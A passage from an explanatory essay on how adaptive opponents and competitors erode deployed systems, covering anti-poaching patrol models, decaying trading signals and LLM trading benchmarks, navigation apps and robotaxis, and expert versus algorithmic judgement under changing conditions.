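Deterrence and displacement are both plausible, but their size is uncertain. The 2021 paper therefore specifies ranges for the poachers' responses and looks for a sequence of patrols that keeps the maximum regret low across those ranges.

### Opponents who learn from their own success

Poachers also respond to what happened to them personally. Kar, Fang and colleagues studied this in *A Game of Thrones* (2015) by recruiting people online to play poachers in a park of 25 cells with nine rangers. Players saw each cell's rewards and the probability that a ranger would be there, then chose where to place a snare. The same people played five rounds over several weeks, and about 38 in each group finished all five. After each round, the researchers fitted a model to the players' behaviour and used it to plan the next round's patrols.

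On average, 75% of the players who succeeded chose a similar kind of cell in the next round, compared with 52% of those who failed. Some of this gap may not come from learning, because a player who likes lightly guarded cells is more likely to succeed and might choose another one anyway.

The researchers' model, SHARP, scores each kind of cell after each round:

score = (successes − failures) / (successes + failures)

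SHARP averages the scores over all rounds so far. If the average is positive, it gives more weight to the animals in such cells and less to the guards when predicting players' choices. For a kind of cell nobody has seen yet, it uses the scores of the five most similar kinds. Because early rounds cover few situations, SHARP adjusts the weights by only a fraction of the average, 1/(N − r) after round r of N. For example, with eight successes and two failures in the first of five rounds, the score is 0.6 and the fraction is 1/4, so the weight on the guards falls by 15% and that on the animals rises by 15%.

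In the second round, every learning model except SHARP did significantly worse than a cautious schedule that used no data and limited the worst possible loss. In one park layout, the rangers' average result was −5.26 with a standard learning model, −0.18 with the cautious schedule and −0.10 with SHARP. In another layout, the standard model needed all five rounds to make up its early losses, and the other two learning models, including the kind PAWS originally used, never did.

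Kar and colleagues trace the failures to a lack of variety in the data. The first schedule showed players only a narrow range of guarding levels, so the models had to guess how players would react to others, and the new schedule relied on those guesses. More players in the first round wouldn't have fixed this. In a real park a round can last months, and a bad schedule in the second round could let poachers kill animals that the population can't replace.

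Online players risk a small bonus, whereas poachers risk arrest or lost income. The players also saw the exact guarding probabilities, which poachers have to infer. The 75% and 52% figures therefore shouldn't go into a patrol plan unadjusted, but suddenly switching to a schedule very different from those in a narrow dataset is dangerous regardless of those figures.

### Measuring what happens where nobody is guarding

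If opponents can move, an evaluation has to cover places and methods that the system doesn't guard. Suppose a park adds patrols to some blocks and uses neighbouring blocks for comparison. Each group starts with 100 snares. The patrolled blocks fall to 60 and the neighbours rise to 130, because most of the deterred poachers moved next door. The patrolled blocks alone suggest a reduction of 40. Comparing the two groups suggests 70, because displacement raised the neighbours' count. The actual reduction across both groups is 10.

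A better test would choose the blocks for extra patrols at random and track three groups: those blocks, their neighbours, and blocks too far away for poachers to reach easily. Separate survey teams would search all three equally hard, since otherwise a rise in snares in the neighbouring blocks could be missed. They would also record bullet cartridges and other signs that poachers had switched methods, just as a bank has to count fraud across all payment types.

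The surveys also need a known detection rate. *Improving Community-Participated Patrol for Anti-Poaching* (2024), which plans joint patrols by rangers and villagers in a protected area in Northeast China, proposes a contest in which participants search for poaching tools whose locations the organisers already know. If searchers found 30% of the tools in open grassland and 10% in dense forest, the park could correct its counts when poachers moved from one to the other.

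An airport can't run such surveys for terrorism, and its managers may not want to. Taylor and colleagues count it as a success for ARMOR if attackers go elsewhere, because the airport bought the system to protect itself. A government responsible for every possible target would have to judge that outcome differently. Taylor and colleagues suggest letting the attacker in the model, and in laboratory games, attack another place instead.

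*Generative AI Against Poaching* (2025) describes planned field tests that would address some of these problems. A new prediction model will be piloted in Murchison Falls and in Cross River National Park in Nigeria. Rangers will again not know the predicted risk, but the researchers intend to keep patrolling similar across the three risk levels and to count snares per kilometre, which would remove the main weakness of the earlier Murchison Falls test. If the results are good, they plan to build the model into SMART, record-keeping software that more than 800 protected areas were already using in 2019. The planned measures would still show only how well the model finds snares, not whether poachers had moved elsewhere.

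## Trading on patterns that competitors wear away

Poachers have to avoid the rangers, but an investment firm's rivals can wear away its profits just by finding the same pattern. Suppose that a group of shares tends to rise by 6% in the year after a certain event, and that every £100 million invested in them beforehand pushes up their price enough to cut the remaining gain by one percentage point. The more firms know the pattern, the less each one earns, even if each invests the amount that suits it best:

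| Firms that know the pattern | Each invests | Gain left | Each earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £300m | 3% | £9m |
| 5 | £100m | 1% | £1m |
| 6 | £86m | 0.86% | £0.73m |
| 11 | £50m | 0.5% | £0.25m |

If the research behind the pattern costs £1 million a year, five firms can break even but a sixth would lose money, so the gain stays at 1%. If AI cut the cost of research to £250,000, eleven firms could break even and the gain would fall to 0.5%.

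In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), the economists Grossman and Stiglitz argued that some profit from trading on research has to remain. If prices already reflected everything research could discover, nobody would pay for research. But if nobody paid for it, prices would contain none of that information, and research would become profitable again. They used the phrase "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium" for the resulting balance, in which prices reflect only part of the information.

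In their model, a trader can pay a cost c to learn part of a share's future return. Other traders see only the price. When informed traders expect a high return, they buy and the price rises, which reveals some of what they know. It doesn't reveal everything, because the number of shares on sale also varies at random and moves the price. As more traders pay for information, each of them gains less, since prices reveal more and there are fewer uninformed traders to profit from. Traders stop switching when paying and not paying are equally attractive. At that point:

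V_price / V_research = e^(2ac)

V_price is the variance of the return for someone who knows only the price, V_research is the variance for someone who has paid for research, and a measures how much traders dislike risk. If a · c = 0.05, the uninformed trader faces 10.5% more variance than the informed one. Halving c, the cost of research, reduces this to 5.1%, so cheaper research makes prices more accurate and gives those who do it less of an advantage. The model covers research in general over a single period, so it can't show how long a particular pattern will last.

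### Separating luck from competition

Some patterns fade because they were never as strong as they looked. Researchers test many possible predictors and tend to publish those with the highest returns, which are often the luckiest. To separate this effect from competition, McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, compared each pattern's returns in three periods:

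- **The original sample**, meaning the years that the published study used. These returns include any luck that helped the pattern get published.
- **The years between the end of the sample and publication.** The original researchers didn't choose the pattern using these data, so the luck should be gone, but few traders know about the pattern yet.
- **The years after publication**, when any trader can read the study and use it.

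McLean and Pontiff (2016) studied 97 variables that earlier research had found to predict which shares would do better than others. Average returns from trading on them were 26% lower after the original sample ended but before publication, and 58% lower after publication, than in the original sample. A pattern that had earned 1% a month would therefore have earned 0.74% before publication and 0.42% afterwards.

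McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as an upper limit on the effect of luck, because some traders may have discovered a pattern before it was published. They attribute the other 32 percentage points to traders who learned from the research. If luck explains the whole 26%, those traders removed 32/74, or 43%, of the return that wasn't due to luck.

These estimates changed considerably as the study developed. McLean and Pontiff's May 2013 draft covered 82 patterns, and an undated draft, *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Returns Predictability?*, covered 95.

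| Version | Patterns | Fall before publication | Fall after publication | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 draft | 82 | 10% | 35% | 25 points |
| Undated draft | 95 | 25% | 56% | 31 points |
| Published paper | 97 | 26% | 58% | 32 points |

The 10% estimate in the 2013 draft was not statistically different from zero. The estimated effect of luck more than doubled between versions, while the part attributed to traders changed less.

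Other results support the role of competition. Returns were higher in portfolios of illiquid shares, which are hard to trade without moving the price, and of shares with large price swings unrelated to the market. Rivals would find it costly or risky to trade away patterns in such shares. Fortune (2012) reported from an early version of the paper that patterns faded most among large, easily traded shares with high dividends. After publication, the returns on different patterns also moved together more, as they would if the same investors had begun trading them all. Returns later fell furthest for the patterns with the highest original returns, but this is weaker evidence because luck had probably inflated those returns the most.

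The period after publication always comes last in this design. If trading became cheaper over the decades, patterns would have weakened in the later years even without publication, and subtracting 26 from 58 doesn't remove that effect. But the studies appeared in different years, so researchers can compare published patterns with unpublished ones in the same year.

The 58% is also an average over all the years after publication, so it isn't a rate of decay. Traders could have removed that much in the first year and no more after that.

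### A claimed half-life of 18 months

Alpha is the part of an investment return that exposure to the market and known styles doesn't explain. Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, claim that widespread use of AI has cut the half-life of a source of alpha from about five years to 18 months. Their formula is:

h = ln 2 / (θ + δ)

Here θ is the natural monthly rate of decay and δ is the extra monthly decay caused by AI traders. With θ = 0.012 and no AI traders, the half-life h is about 58 months. For a half-life of 18 months, total decay must be 0.0385 per month, so δ must be about 0.0265. After five years, a pattern would keep 49% of its original alpha at the slower rate but only 10% at the faster one.

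The extra decay depends on how many firms trade and how similar their models are:

δ = N · φ · ρ · a / λ

N is the number of institutions, φ the share of them that use AI, ρ the similarity of their signals, a how aggressively they trade, and λ how much their trades move prices. With Meng and Chen's baseline values of N = 100, φ = 0.7 and ρ = 0.6, a/λ has to be about 0.00063 to produce 18 months. Halving that ratio would give 27 months, and doubling it would give 11.

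However, Meng and Chen work backwards to δ from a half-life of 18 months, instead of measuring this ratio and calculating the half-life from it. Their table of parameters describes the 18 months as the realised half-life of recent patterns, but they don't show the returns behind it. The "natural" rate has a similar problem, because they base it on McLean and Pontiff's results for the period after publication, which already include the reaction of human traders.

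Meng and Chen's empirical results come from calibrated simulations. They generated artificial portfolios statistically similar to those in American regulatory filings, and found that the portfolios became 42% more alike between 2013 and 2024. In simulated fund returns, the typical quantitative fund's alpha fell from 3.6% to 1.0% a year, but they had calibrated these returns to match a fall in half-lives from 60 months to 18. They acknowledge that the evidence doesn't establish that AI caused any decay. They propose better tests, such as comparing funds that trade on text with other funds before and after the release of ChatGPT, but give only the results they would expect.

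In the basic model, prices drift away from true values at random and return at the rate θ + δ. The half-life h therefore measures how quickly one such gap closes, not how quickly profits decline. New gaps keep opening, so if the number of AI traders stays constant, the average profit holds steady at a lower level, in this case 31% of what it was without AI.

Meng and Chen also write that each additional AI trader shortens the half-life by more than the last, but their formula implies that each shortens it by less. If a/λ stays constant, raising the share of institutions using AI from zero to 10% cuts the half-life by 14 months, while raising it from 60% to 70% cuts it by only two.

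Their premise that AI traders will find similar patterns has some support. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, cite one study in which eight language models' predictions of share prices tended to move together. In another, ten AI forecasters in a prediction market provided only as much information as 1.4 independent ones. If firms rely on such models, when one firm finds a pattern, the others are likely to find it too.

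### Testing language models as traders

Published results for trading agents built on language models are hard to compare. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 systems tested in real or simulated trading. Researchers reported keeping training and test data in time order for only 50 of them, and including trading costs for 47.

Wang (2026) built a stricter test in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*. Six models from four companies traded 56 large American stocks in simulations of three markets: the crash and recovery of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and the rising market of January to November 2026. After every fifth trading day, each agent received prices, indicators and news, and could buy or sell. The simulation carried out its orders at the next day's opening prices and charged realistic costs.

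A test on past data can accidentally give an agent information from the future. Wang tested a rule that buys a share after good earnings news and bets against it after bad news. When he matched headlines to prices by date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. But 178 of the headlines had appeared after that day's market closed, so the rule was trading on news that hadn't been published yet. When he matched them by the minute of publication and traded at the next opening price, the rule lost 0.067% per trade. The benchmark therefore shows agents only headlines published before the close.

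Some models may also have read about 2020 and 2022 in training. In "blind" runs, the benchmark replaces company names with codes, removes dates and rescales prices. Wang separately tested what the models remembered of past markets. To check the software for leaks of future data, the benchmark replaces every price and headline after a chosen day with random ones and confirms that everything the agent saw up to that day stays the same. Wang planted 48 leaks to test this check. It caught all of them when the chosen days were days the agent traded, but missed 12 when the days were set at fixed points in the period.

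To find each run's alpha, he fitted this equation to its daily returns:

return above cash = alpha + b₁ · market + b₂ · size + b₃ · growth + b₄ · momentum + noise

The b values measure how much the portfolio moved with the whole market, small companies, growth shares and recent winners. An agent that simply holds shares in a rising market gets a high b₁ but no alpha.

None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, and the average was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. The average is more informative than the individual results because a single run's alpha had a typical standard error of 7.2 percentage points a year, so only an alpha of about 14% or more would have been significant. An agent with a true alpha of 3% a year would need about 23 years of trading to have a 50% chance of reaching significance.

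The individual trades were not impressive either. Wang compared each one with the same trade in a randomly chosen share from the same sector on the same day. On average, the agents' runs ranked at the 54th percentile, compared with the 50th expected by chance.

The five models that traded regularly all preferred shares with good news, but the news score had almost no relation to returns over the following week. Wang also tested two models without headlines, and their returns barely changed. One explanation is that other traders had already reacted to the news. In 2026, ten heavily covered shares moved by an average of 0.40% in the direction of earnings news within about an hour. But a trader who bought or sold at that point and held until the next day's close would have made a further 0.41% after costs. This further gain is not statistically different from zero, but with only 143 events,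 the estimate is too uncertain to show that the news had lost its value.

### Why a lack of alpha does not prove decay

Wang's benchmark didn't establish that these agents ever had an edge to lose. They received public prices and headlines but no private signal. They traded only the largest American companies, where McLean and Pontiff's results suggest patterns are hardest to profit from. The agents also had no long-term memory, so they couldn't build up deployment experience that might later go stale.

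Comparing the three markets in date order doesn't reveal any decay either. Average alpha in GPT-5.6 Luna's blind runs rose from −8.4% in 2020 to −3.0% in 2022 and 3.5% in 2026. Llama 3.2, a much smaller model, fell from 7.7% to 2.7% to −8.7%. Neither trend is reliable, given the large standard errors and the chance that the models had memorized the earlier years.

To show that experience had gone stale, a researcher would need a strategy that had demonstrated alpha on data not used to choose it. The researcher would then keep the strategy fixed and track its alpha as competitors discovered it. Comparing the fixed strategy with one retrained on recent data would show how much of the lost alpha retraining could recover.

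### What wears out and what lasts

The part of a trading firm's experience that wears out is its knowledge of specific signals, such as that a certain kind of share rises after a certain kind of event. Even these signals may keep some value, since the published patterns McLean and Pontiff studied kept 42% of their original return on average. In Wang's tests, an old and widely known trend-following rule returned 19.0% in 2026 and 67.4% in 2020, more than any of the agents. But he doesn't report the rule's alpha, and the test used shares of companies already known to have grown large. Holding equal amounts of all of them would have returned 40.1% in 2020.

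Skill at trading cheaply stays useful from one signal to the next, and it can determine whether a weak signal is profitable. When GPT-5.6 Luna rated the tone of headlines, its ratings slightly predicted the next day's returns. But 82% of the top-rated shares were replaced each day, so a cost of 0.027% on each purchase and sale wiped out the gain. A firm that had learned to trade for 0.01% could have kept some of it.

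Controlling risk is another lasting skill, and the agents were good at following instructions about it. When Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least 30% of its money in cash in uncertain or dangerous markets, the share it held in stocks fell by 30 percentage points on average, and its largest loss from a peak shrank by 9 points. The same rule doesn't always raise returns, though. Telling the model to keep 30% in cash at all times raised its return by 11.9 points in 2022 but lowered it by 21.4 points in 2020, when prices recovered quickly.

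The methods for finding and testing signals also stay useful after any one signal stops working. Checks for leaked information and comparisons with random trades will work on next year's patterns. They protect a firm from spending money on signals that never worked, but they can't guarantee that it will find new ones that do.

### Whether firms find signals faster than they lose them

Decay makes this search more expensive. To maintain a stock of signals worth 20 fresh ones, a firm must find about three a year if their half-life is 58 months, but about nine if it is 18 months. Each discovery is also worth less. A signal that earns £100,000 in its first month and then decays exponentially earns about £8.3 million over its life with the longer half-life, and £2.6 million with the shorter one. The firm can therefore keep going only if the cost of finding a signal also falls. AI may reduce that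 cost, but competitors get the same benefit.

Meng and Chen include this race in a second part of their model, where trading erodes the signals themselves and new ones appear. They set the rate of renewal at 0.02 per round of retraining and the strength of erosion at 0.25. Renewal then balances erosion when AI trading on a signal reaches 8% of the maximum the market can sustain (0.02/0.25). If renewal were twice as fast, signals could withstand twice as much trading. But the 0.02, described as a rate of discovering new patterns, is an assumption and doesn't come from records of what any fund found or lost.

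Wang's benchmark can't answer the question either, because its agents weren't searching for new signals. Xia and colleagues list the decline of trading strategies as an open problem. A fund's total return isn't enough to settle it, since a steady return may come from new signals, old ones that lasted, or exposure to a rising market. Direct evidence would require funds to record when they began using each signal, including those they later abandoned, and how much alpha it produced from then on. The data would also have to include funds that closed, since they probably lost signals fastest. Few firms would want to publish such records while the signals still worked.

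If Grossman and Stiglitz are right, machine-learning funds as a group probably won't stay far ahead for long. If finding signals earned much more than it cost, more firms would search for them, and existing signals would lose their value sooner. One fund could still stay ahead by searching more cheaply than its rivals or by using data they don't have.

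## Routing and driving among people who adjust to the machine

Popularity ruins a quick route much as it ruins a trading pattern. Suppose 1,000 commuters choose each morning between two identical roads, and the travel time on a road, in minutes, is:

20 + 80 · (share of drivers on that road)

An even split between roads A and B gives everyone 60 minutes. If 600 drivers happen to take A on Monday, A takes 68 minutes and B takes 52. An app that recommends the previous day's faster road sends everyone to B on Tuesday. B then takes 100 minutes, while a lone driver on A would need 20. On Wednesday the app sends everyone to A. Its advice is wrong each day even though its data are accurate.

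The swings are smaller when fewer drivers follow the app. If a share q of drivers follows it and the others divide evenly, the average time is 60 + 40q² minutes. That is 61.6 minutes when a fifth of drivers follow the app and 70 when half do.

The app can also split its recommendations. If the right split is unknown, it can adjust gradually, for example by shifting half a percentage point of traffic for each minute of difference between the roads' travel times. Monday's 16-minute gap would then move 8 points of traffic, leaving a split of 52 to 48, and the next step would bring it to 50.4 to 49.6. Shifting 1.5 points per minute would instead overshoot by more each day, taking road A's share from 60% to 36% and then to 70%. In this example, traffic settles only if the app shifts less than 1.25 points per minute, for the same reason that retraining settles only under limited negative feedback.

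In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) used this travel-time formula in a game with 50 AI agents, all running on the same small GPT model. When the agents knew only their own recent travel times, almost all of them changed roads every day and averaged 96 minutes. A daily tip naming the less crowded road cut the average to 64 minutes. When the researchers added a warning that many drivers would see the tip and switch, about 96% of the agents stayed on the crowded road, and the average rose to 95 minutes. This pattern lasted all 100 rounds, although an agent that switched alone would typically have saved 69 minutes.

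Warning only some of the agents worked better. In groups of 20, the researchers gave the tip and warning to some agents and the previous day's travel times to the rest:

| Agents warned | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 71 |
| 5 | 65 |
| 10 | 69 |
| 15 | 80 |
| 20 | 95 |

With reasoning switched on, the same model never locked onto one road, but the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default setting, locked onto one even without the warning. Every prompt also included an instruction to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged the agents to outguess each other.

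Groups of 20 people averaged about 62 minutes, whether they received travel times or the tip and warning. Some people habitually followed the information and others did the opposite, so their choices roughly balanced. Agents built on one model varied much less in this way.

### What navigation apps have done to real traffic

Real drivers can choose among many routes, and only some drivers follow an app. Arora et al. (2021) simulated Google Maps use in Salt Lake City and found that it cut users' travel time by 6.5% on average. But the traffic data dates from the Covid-19 pandemic, and the saving for users doesn't show how other drivers' travel times changed.

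Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, varied the share of drivers who followed a navigation app from zero to 100% in simulations of Florence, Milan and Rome. The other drivers took roughly the fastest route, with random errors. In heavy traffic, full adoption reduced the number of road segments in use by 4% to 14%, depending on the city and the app. The effect on carbon dioxide emissions, which rise with stop-and-go driving, varied much more. In Milan, Google Maps and TomTom cut emissions by 19% to 22% at full adoption. In Rome, emissions were lowest when 40% of drivers used Google Maps, and with wider use they rose to 2% above their level without the app.

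The recommended routes in these simulations reflected typical traffic, so the apps couldn't steer drivers away from jams their own advice had caused. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (Toso, Frasca and Kibangou, 2023) models apps that do respond to current conditions. The paper proves that traffic in its model settles, but sometimes in a state where part of it can't get through and a queue builds up at the starting point.

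The best field evidence comes from a six-month Google experiment in ten large American cities, described in *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026). In each city, the researchers picked about 100 congested road segments. On some days Google Maps steered drivers away from these segments onto routes that took about as long, and on the days in between it gave its usual directions. Rerouting a random selection of drivers on the same day wouldn't have given a clean comparison, because the other drivers would also have benefited from the emptier roads.

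The change altered fewer than 2% of observed trips. Speeds rose by about 2% on the chosen segments and by about 0.35% across all affected roads, including those that received the extra traffic. A 0.35% increase saves about six seconds on a 30-minute trip. Spreading drivers out therefore helped a little compared with the app's usual advice, but the experiment didn't test whether the app itself makes traffic better or worse. Alternating days also gave drivers little time to adapt. If the improvement were permanent, people who had been avoiding the congested roads might return to them.

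The evidence that navigation apps have increased traffic on minor roads has weakened. In *The impact of digital navigation on travel behaviour*, Metz (2022) cited official figures showing that traffic on Britain's minor roads grew by 26% between 2010 and 2019, compared with 12% on major roads. He argued that delivery vans could explain only a small part of the growth and concluded that navigation apps were the most likely main cause. Later that year, a government review cut the rise to 10% and found no increase in London, where the earlier figures had shown almost 60% (Guernsey Press, 2022). According to TransportXtra, the sample of roads used for the 2009 estimate contained too many quiet ones, which exaggerated the later growth.

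After this correction, minor roads no longer seem to have gained traffic faster than major ones, so the national totals give little support to Metz's explanation. *Road traffic estimates in Great Britain, 2025* puts traffic on England's local minor roads at about its 2019 level.

Navigation apps may still have caused problems on particular streets. *Traffic jam by GPS* (Schade, Savino and colleagues, 2024) analysed 90 news articles about such problems, including congestion and accidents. Towns responded by closing streets, lowering speed limits and banning turns. News articles can't show how common the problems are. The towns' responses matter because they change the road network an app has learned. They can also harm the town. Leonia, New Jersey, closed many streets to through traffic at commuting hours, and Techdirt's *Why Navigation Apps, Working Properly, Can Make Traffic Flows Worse*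 reports that local businesses suffered.

### The car that always yields

People can also learn to take advantage of a machine's predictable behaviour. Ezaki and colleagues put five people in a group with 15 AI agents that had all received the tip and the warning. The people knew that some players were AI agents, but not how many. By the last ten rounds, 95% of the people's choices were for the road that the agents avoided. Over the main part of the game, travel time averaged 44 minutes for people and 80 minutes for agents.

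*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) applied similar reasoning to self-driving cars. When a pedestrian and a driver meet at a crossing without a signal, each would rather go first, but both would rather wait than collide. Game theorists call this a game of chicken. Pedestrians usually wait because the driver might be drunk, distracted or unwilling to stop.

Suppose a pedestrian considers being hit 100,000 times as bad as waiting ten seconds. Stepping out then makes sense only if the chance that the car fails to stop is below about 1 in 100,000. If that chance is 1 in 10,000 for a human driver and 1 in a million for a self-driving car, the pedestrian waits for the human driver but steps out in front of the self-driving car.

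This requires the pedestrian to recognise a self-driving car. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* notes Millard-Ball's point that people may keep waiting while they can't tell the two kinds of car apart. The car also has to be physically able to stop. At speed v and deceleration a, it needs a distance of

v² / (2a)

A car travelling at 40 km/h and braking firmly at 7 metres per second squared needs about 9 metres to stop, plus the distance it covers before it reacts. Stepping out 5 metres ahead of it would be dangerous even if its software is designed to yield to pedestrians.

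Under Millard-Ball's model, pedestrians could cross whenever they liked if the conditions hold. City districts might become friendlier to people on foot, but his university, UC Santa Cruz, explains that slow journeys might discourage people from using autonomous cars. He told HERE, in *Will autonomous cars really improve safety?*, that the model is "certainly not a prediction" because several outcomes are possible.

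### How people and robotaxis have behaved

Robotaxis are driverless cars that carry paying passengers, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has provided most of the public evidence. On five rides in San Francisco in June 2023, a reporter for Tech Brew (2023) saw pedestrians and drivers keep well away from the car, apparently unsure what it would do. More recent accounts describe less caution. One driver admitted to regularly cutting off Waymos in InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos*. In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), a passenger explained that when a robotaxi hesitates, another vehicle may cut in and keep it from moving forward at all.

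These accounts fit Millard-Ball's model, but they don't show how often people exploit robotaxis. Some of the behaviour may not come from learning about robotaxis, since many drivers would pass a hesitant human too. Waymo's cars also don't always yield. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) describes how a Washington Post columnist recorded more than a dozen of them driving past while he tried to cross at a marked crosswalk.

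Waymo has since made its cars more assertive. They used to wait for minutes behind badly parked vehicles and hesitate too long when merging, according to electrive's *Waymo’s driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025). The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reports that they now cross a double line to get around a stopped delivery truck, as a human driver would. WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets* reports that William Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, saw one creep forward before a pedestrian had finished crossing, and describes this behavior as new for such cars.

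MotorBiscuit reports that Chris Ludwick, a senior director at Waymo, told reporters that the old, overly polite style had disrupted traffic and that the company needed the change to expand in busy San Francisco. This explains why Waymo would want its cars to stop blocking the road, but it isn't evidence that people had been bullying them.

MotorBiscuit also reports that the federal road-safety regulator opened an investigation into Waymo cars that allegedly passed stopped school buses, after schools in Austin counted 19 violations. Police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn but couldn't issue a ticket because the car had no human driver. EVMagz's *Waymo Robotaxis Shift to More Assertive Driving Style, Confirmed by Alphabet Unit* says that a California law due to take effect in July 2026 would make operators liable for such violations. None of these reports shows that the assertive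 style caused the violations.

Waymo's safety figures show no obvious harm from the change. In December 2025, when its cars had driven 100 million miles, the company reported 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers have. Slotkin, in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, later gave the company's figure as 94% over more than 220 million miles. The cities and the human comparison may have changed between the two reports, and counts of serious crashes can't show whether pedestrians now face more near misses.

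### Telling a reaction from an unfamiliar situation

In December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark across a third of the city. Waymo's cars treated the dead signals as four-way stops, but some also sent a remote team requests for confirmation before crossing. According to Slotkin, the requests arrived faster than the team could answer them, and cars stopped with their hazard lights blinking, several at the same junctions. Waymo later said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, and Slotkin reports no crashes or injuries.

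Many cars failed in the same way at once, but nobody had changed their behaviour to defeat them. The rule for dead signals hadn't changed either. Waymo lacked the capacity to answer many confirmation requests at the same time. Larger remote teams, or cars that need less confirmation, would still help in the next power cut, because power cuts don't change in response to these fixes.

Other failures came from unfamiliar conditions. In April 2026, an empty Waymo drove into floodwater in San Antonio. In June, the company recalled its software and suspended highway driving after several cars entered stretches closed for construction. A fleet that expands into new cities will meet more such situations even if people there treat its cars as they treat other cars.

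An operator could detect a real reaction by counting how often other drivers cut in front of its cars and comparing this with human-driven taxis on the same streets. Suppose the robotaxis record 20 cut-ins per 1,000 km in their first month in a city and 32 a year later, while the human taxis go from 18 to 20. The robotaxis' rate rose by 10 more than the human taxis' rate, which suggests that people have learned something about the robotaxis, provided their driving style stayed the same. A high rate from the first day would point to hesitant driving instead. The operator could also send out some cars without visible markings or sensors, because people can exploit a robotaxi's caution only if they recognise it.

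### Which driving experience lasts

The formula for braking distance will be the same in ten years, although the car must still estimate how slippery the road is. Most road rules change slowly, and an operator can usually read about a new one before it takes effect. Experience of recognising cyclists or judging a gap in traffic should therefore keep most of its value.

Local customs are harder to learn because nobody publishes them. A passenger in the 2026 robotaxi study mentioned drivers who flash their headlights in thanks or honk briefly before a blind bend, which the robotaxis didn't do. Such customs may last for years in one city but be of little use in another.

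Other people's expectations of the robotaxi can change fastest, partly because the operator changes how the car drives. Records from the years when Waymo's cars waited patiently show how drivers treat a patient car. Once the cars merge more firmly, some of those drivers will give way, and the old records will overstate how often drivers push in. Similarly, the behavior of nervous pedestrians in 2023 may not predict the behavior of people who now see robotaxis every day.

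This experience is also quick to replace. When a car begins to merge, its sensors record within seconds whether the driver beside it slows down, so there is almost no label delay of the kind that makes fraud hard to track. Serious crashes are too rare to provide such rapid feedback, so the operator will learn that a new driving style saves time long before it learns that the style has made serious injuries slightly more common.

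### Whether traffic belongs with fraud

A thief gains what the bank or its customer loses. A driver who cuts in front of a robotaxi also gains a few seconds by delaying it, but has a strong reason to leave it room to brake, because a crash would harm both sides. The robotaxi mostly loses time, which can still hurt the business, since a ten-second delay at each of 12 crossings adds two minutes to a ride.

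In route choice, people's adaptation can even improve the machine's results. Ezaki and colleagues studied mixed groups of 15 agents and five people. If all the agents had taken one road and the people had split evenly between the two roads, the agents would have taken 90 minutes and the group would have averaged 82.5. With the people almost always on the other road, the agents took about 80 minutes and the group averaged 71. The people gained most, but they did so by leaving the road the agents were crowding.

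In traffic, therefore, most people are just reacting to the system, though a few are trying to defeat it. Some residents tried to keep drivers off their streets by reporting fake crashes to Waze, a navigation app, and New Hampshire Public Radio (2016) reported that Waze had begun to counter the false reports. Waze has an advantage that a bank often lacks, because it also measures speeds through its users' phones and can check a reported crash within minutes by seeing whether cars are still moving normally along the street.

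## Comparing AI with human experts when conditions change

A change in conditions can make a human expert's experience out of date too. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein came from rival schools, one sceptical of expert intuition and the other admiring, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The environment must contain regular signs of what is coming, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them.

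Fire commanders often meet both conditions. A burning building usually shows warning signs before it collapses, and commanders soon find out whether their hunch was right. Stock pickers don't meet the first condition, because any public sign of a share's future price would already have moved the price.

Expert intuition depends on a regular environment and useful feedback, and change can damage either. Firefighters who know ordinary buildings may misjudge a skyscraper with unexpected damage to its heat shielding. Feedback can also mislead, as in Kahneman and Klein's retelling of the story of a doctor who seemed able to spot patients about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands, and so gave them the disease. His predictions changed the outcomes he was learning from, as a deployed model's predictions can.

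### Measuring the loss on both sides

A fair test of whether AI copes with a change worse than people do must measure how much performance experts lose, as well as how much the model loses. The experts' loss can be expressed, for example, as a share of their advantage over guessing, similar to the measure Xiong and colleagues used for ageing hospital models.

Suppose guessing is right half the time, and that when conditions change, a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 75% while a group of experts falls from 80% to 72%. The model has lost 37.5% of its advantage over guessing and the experts have lost about 27%, but the model is still more accurate.

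The speed of recovery also matters. If the model loses 15 points and engineers fix it after two weeks, the total loss is 30 point-weeks. If the experts improve steadily over 40 weeks, they lose 160 point-weeks. The experts therefore lose less on the first day but more over the year. In a fair comparison, both also have the same information and face the same cases at the same time, but few published comparisons meet these conditions.

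Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared experts' judgements with mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies, the experts did better in 8, and the two did about equally well in 65. Much of the rules' advantage came from consistency, since people often judge the same case differently on different days. But a rule remains consistent even after it stops being right. Kahneman and Klein therefore recommend algorithms only where changing conditions are unlikely to make them obsolete, and only under human supervision.

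### Why a model might lose more

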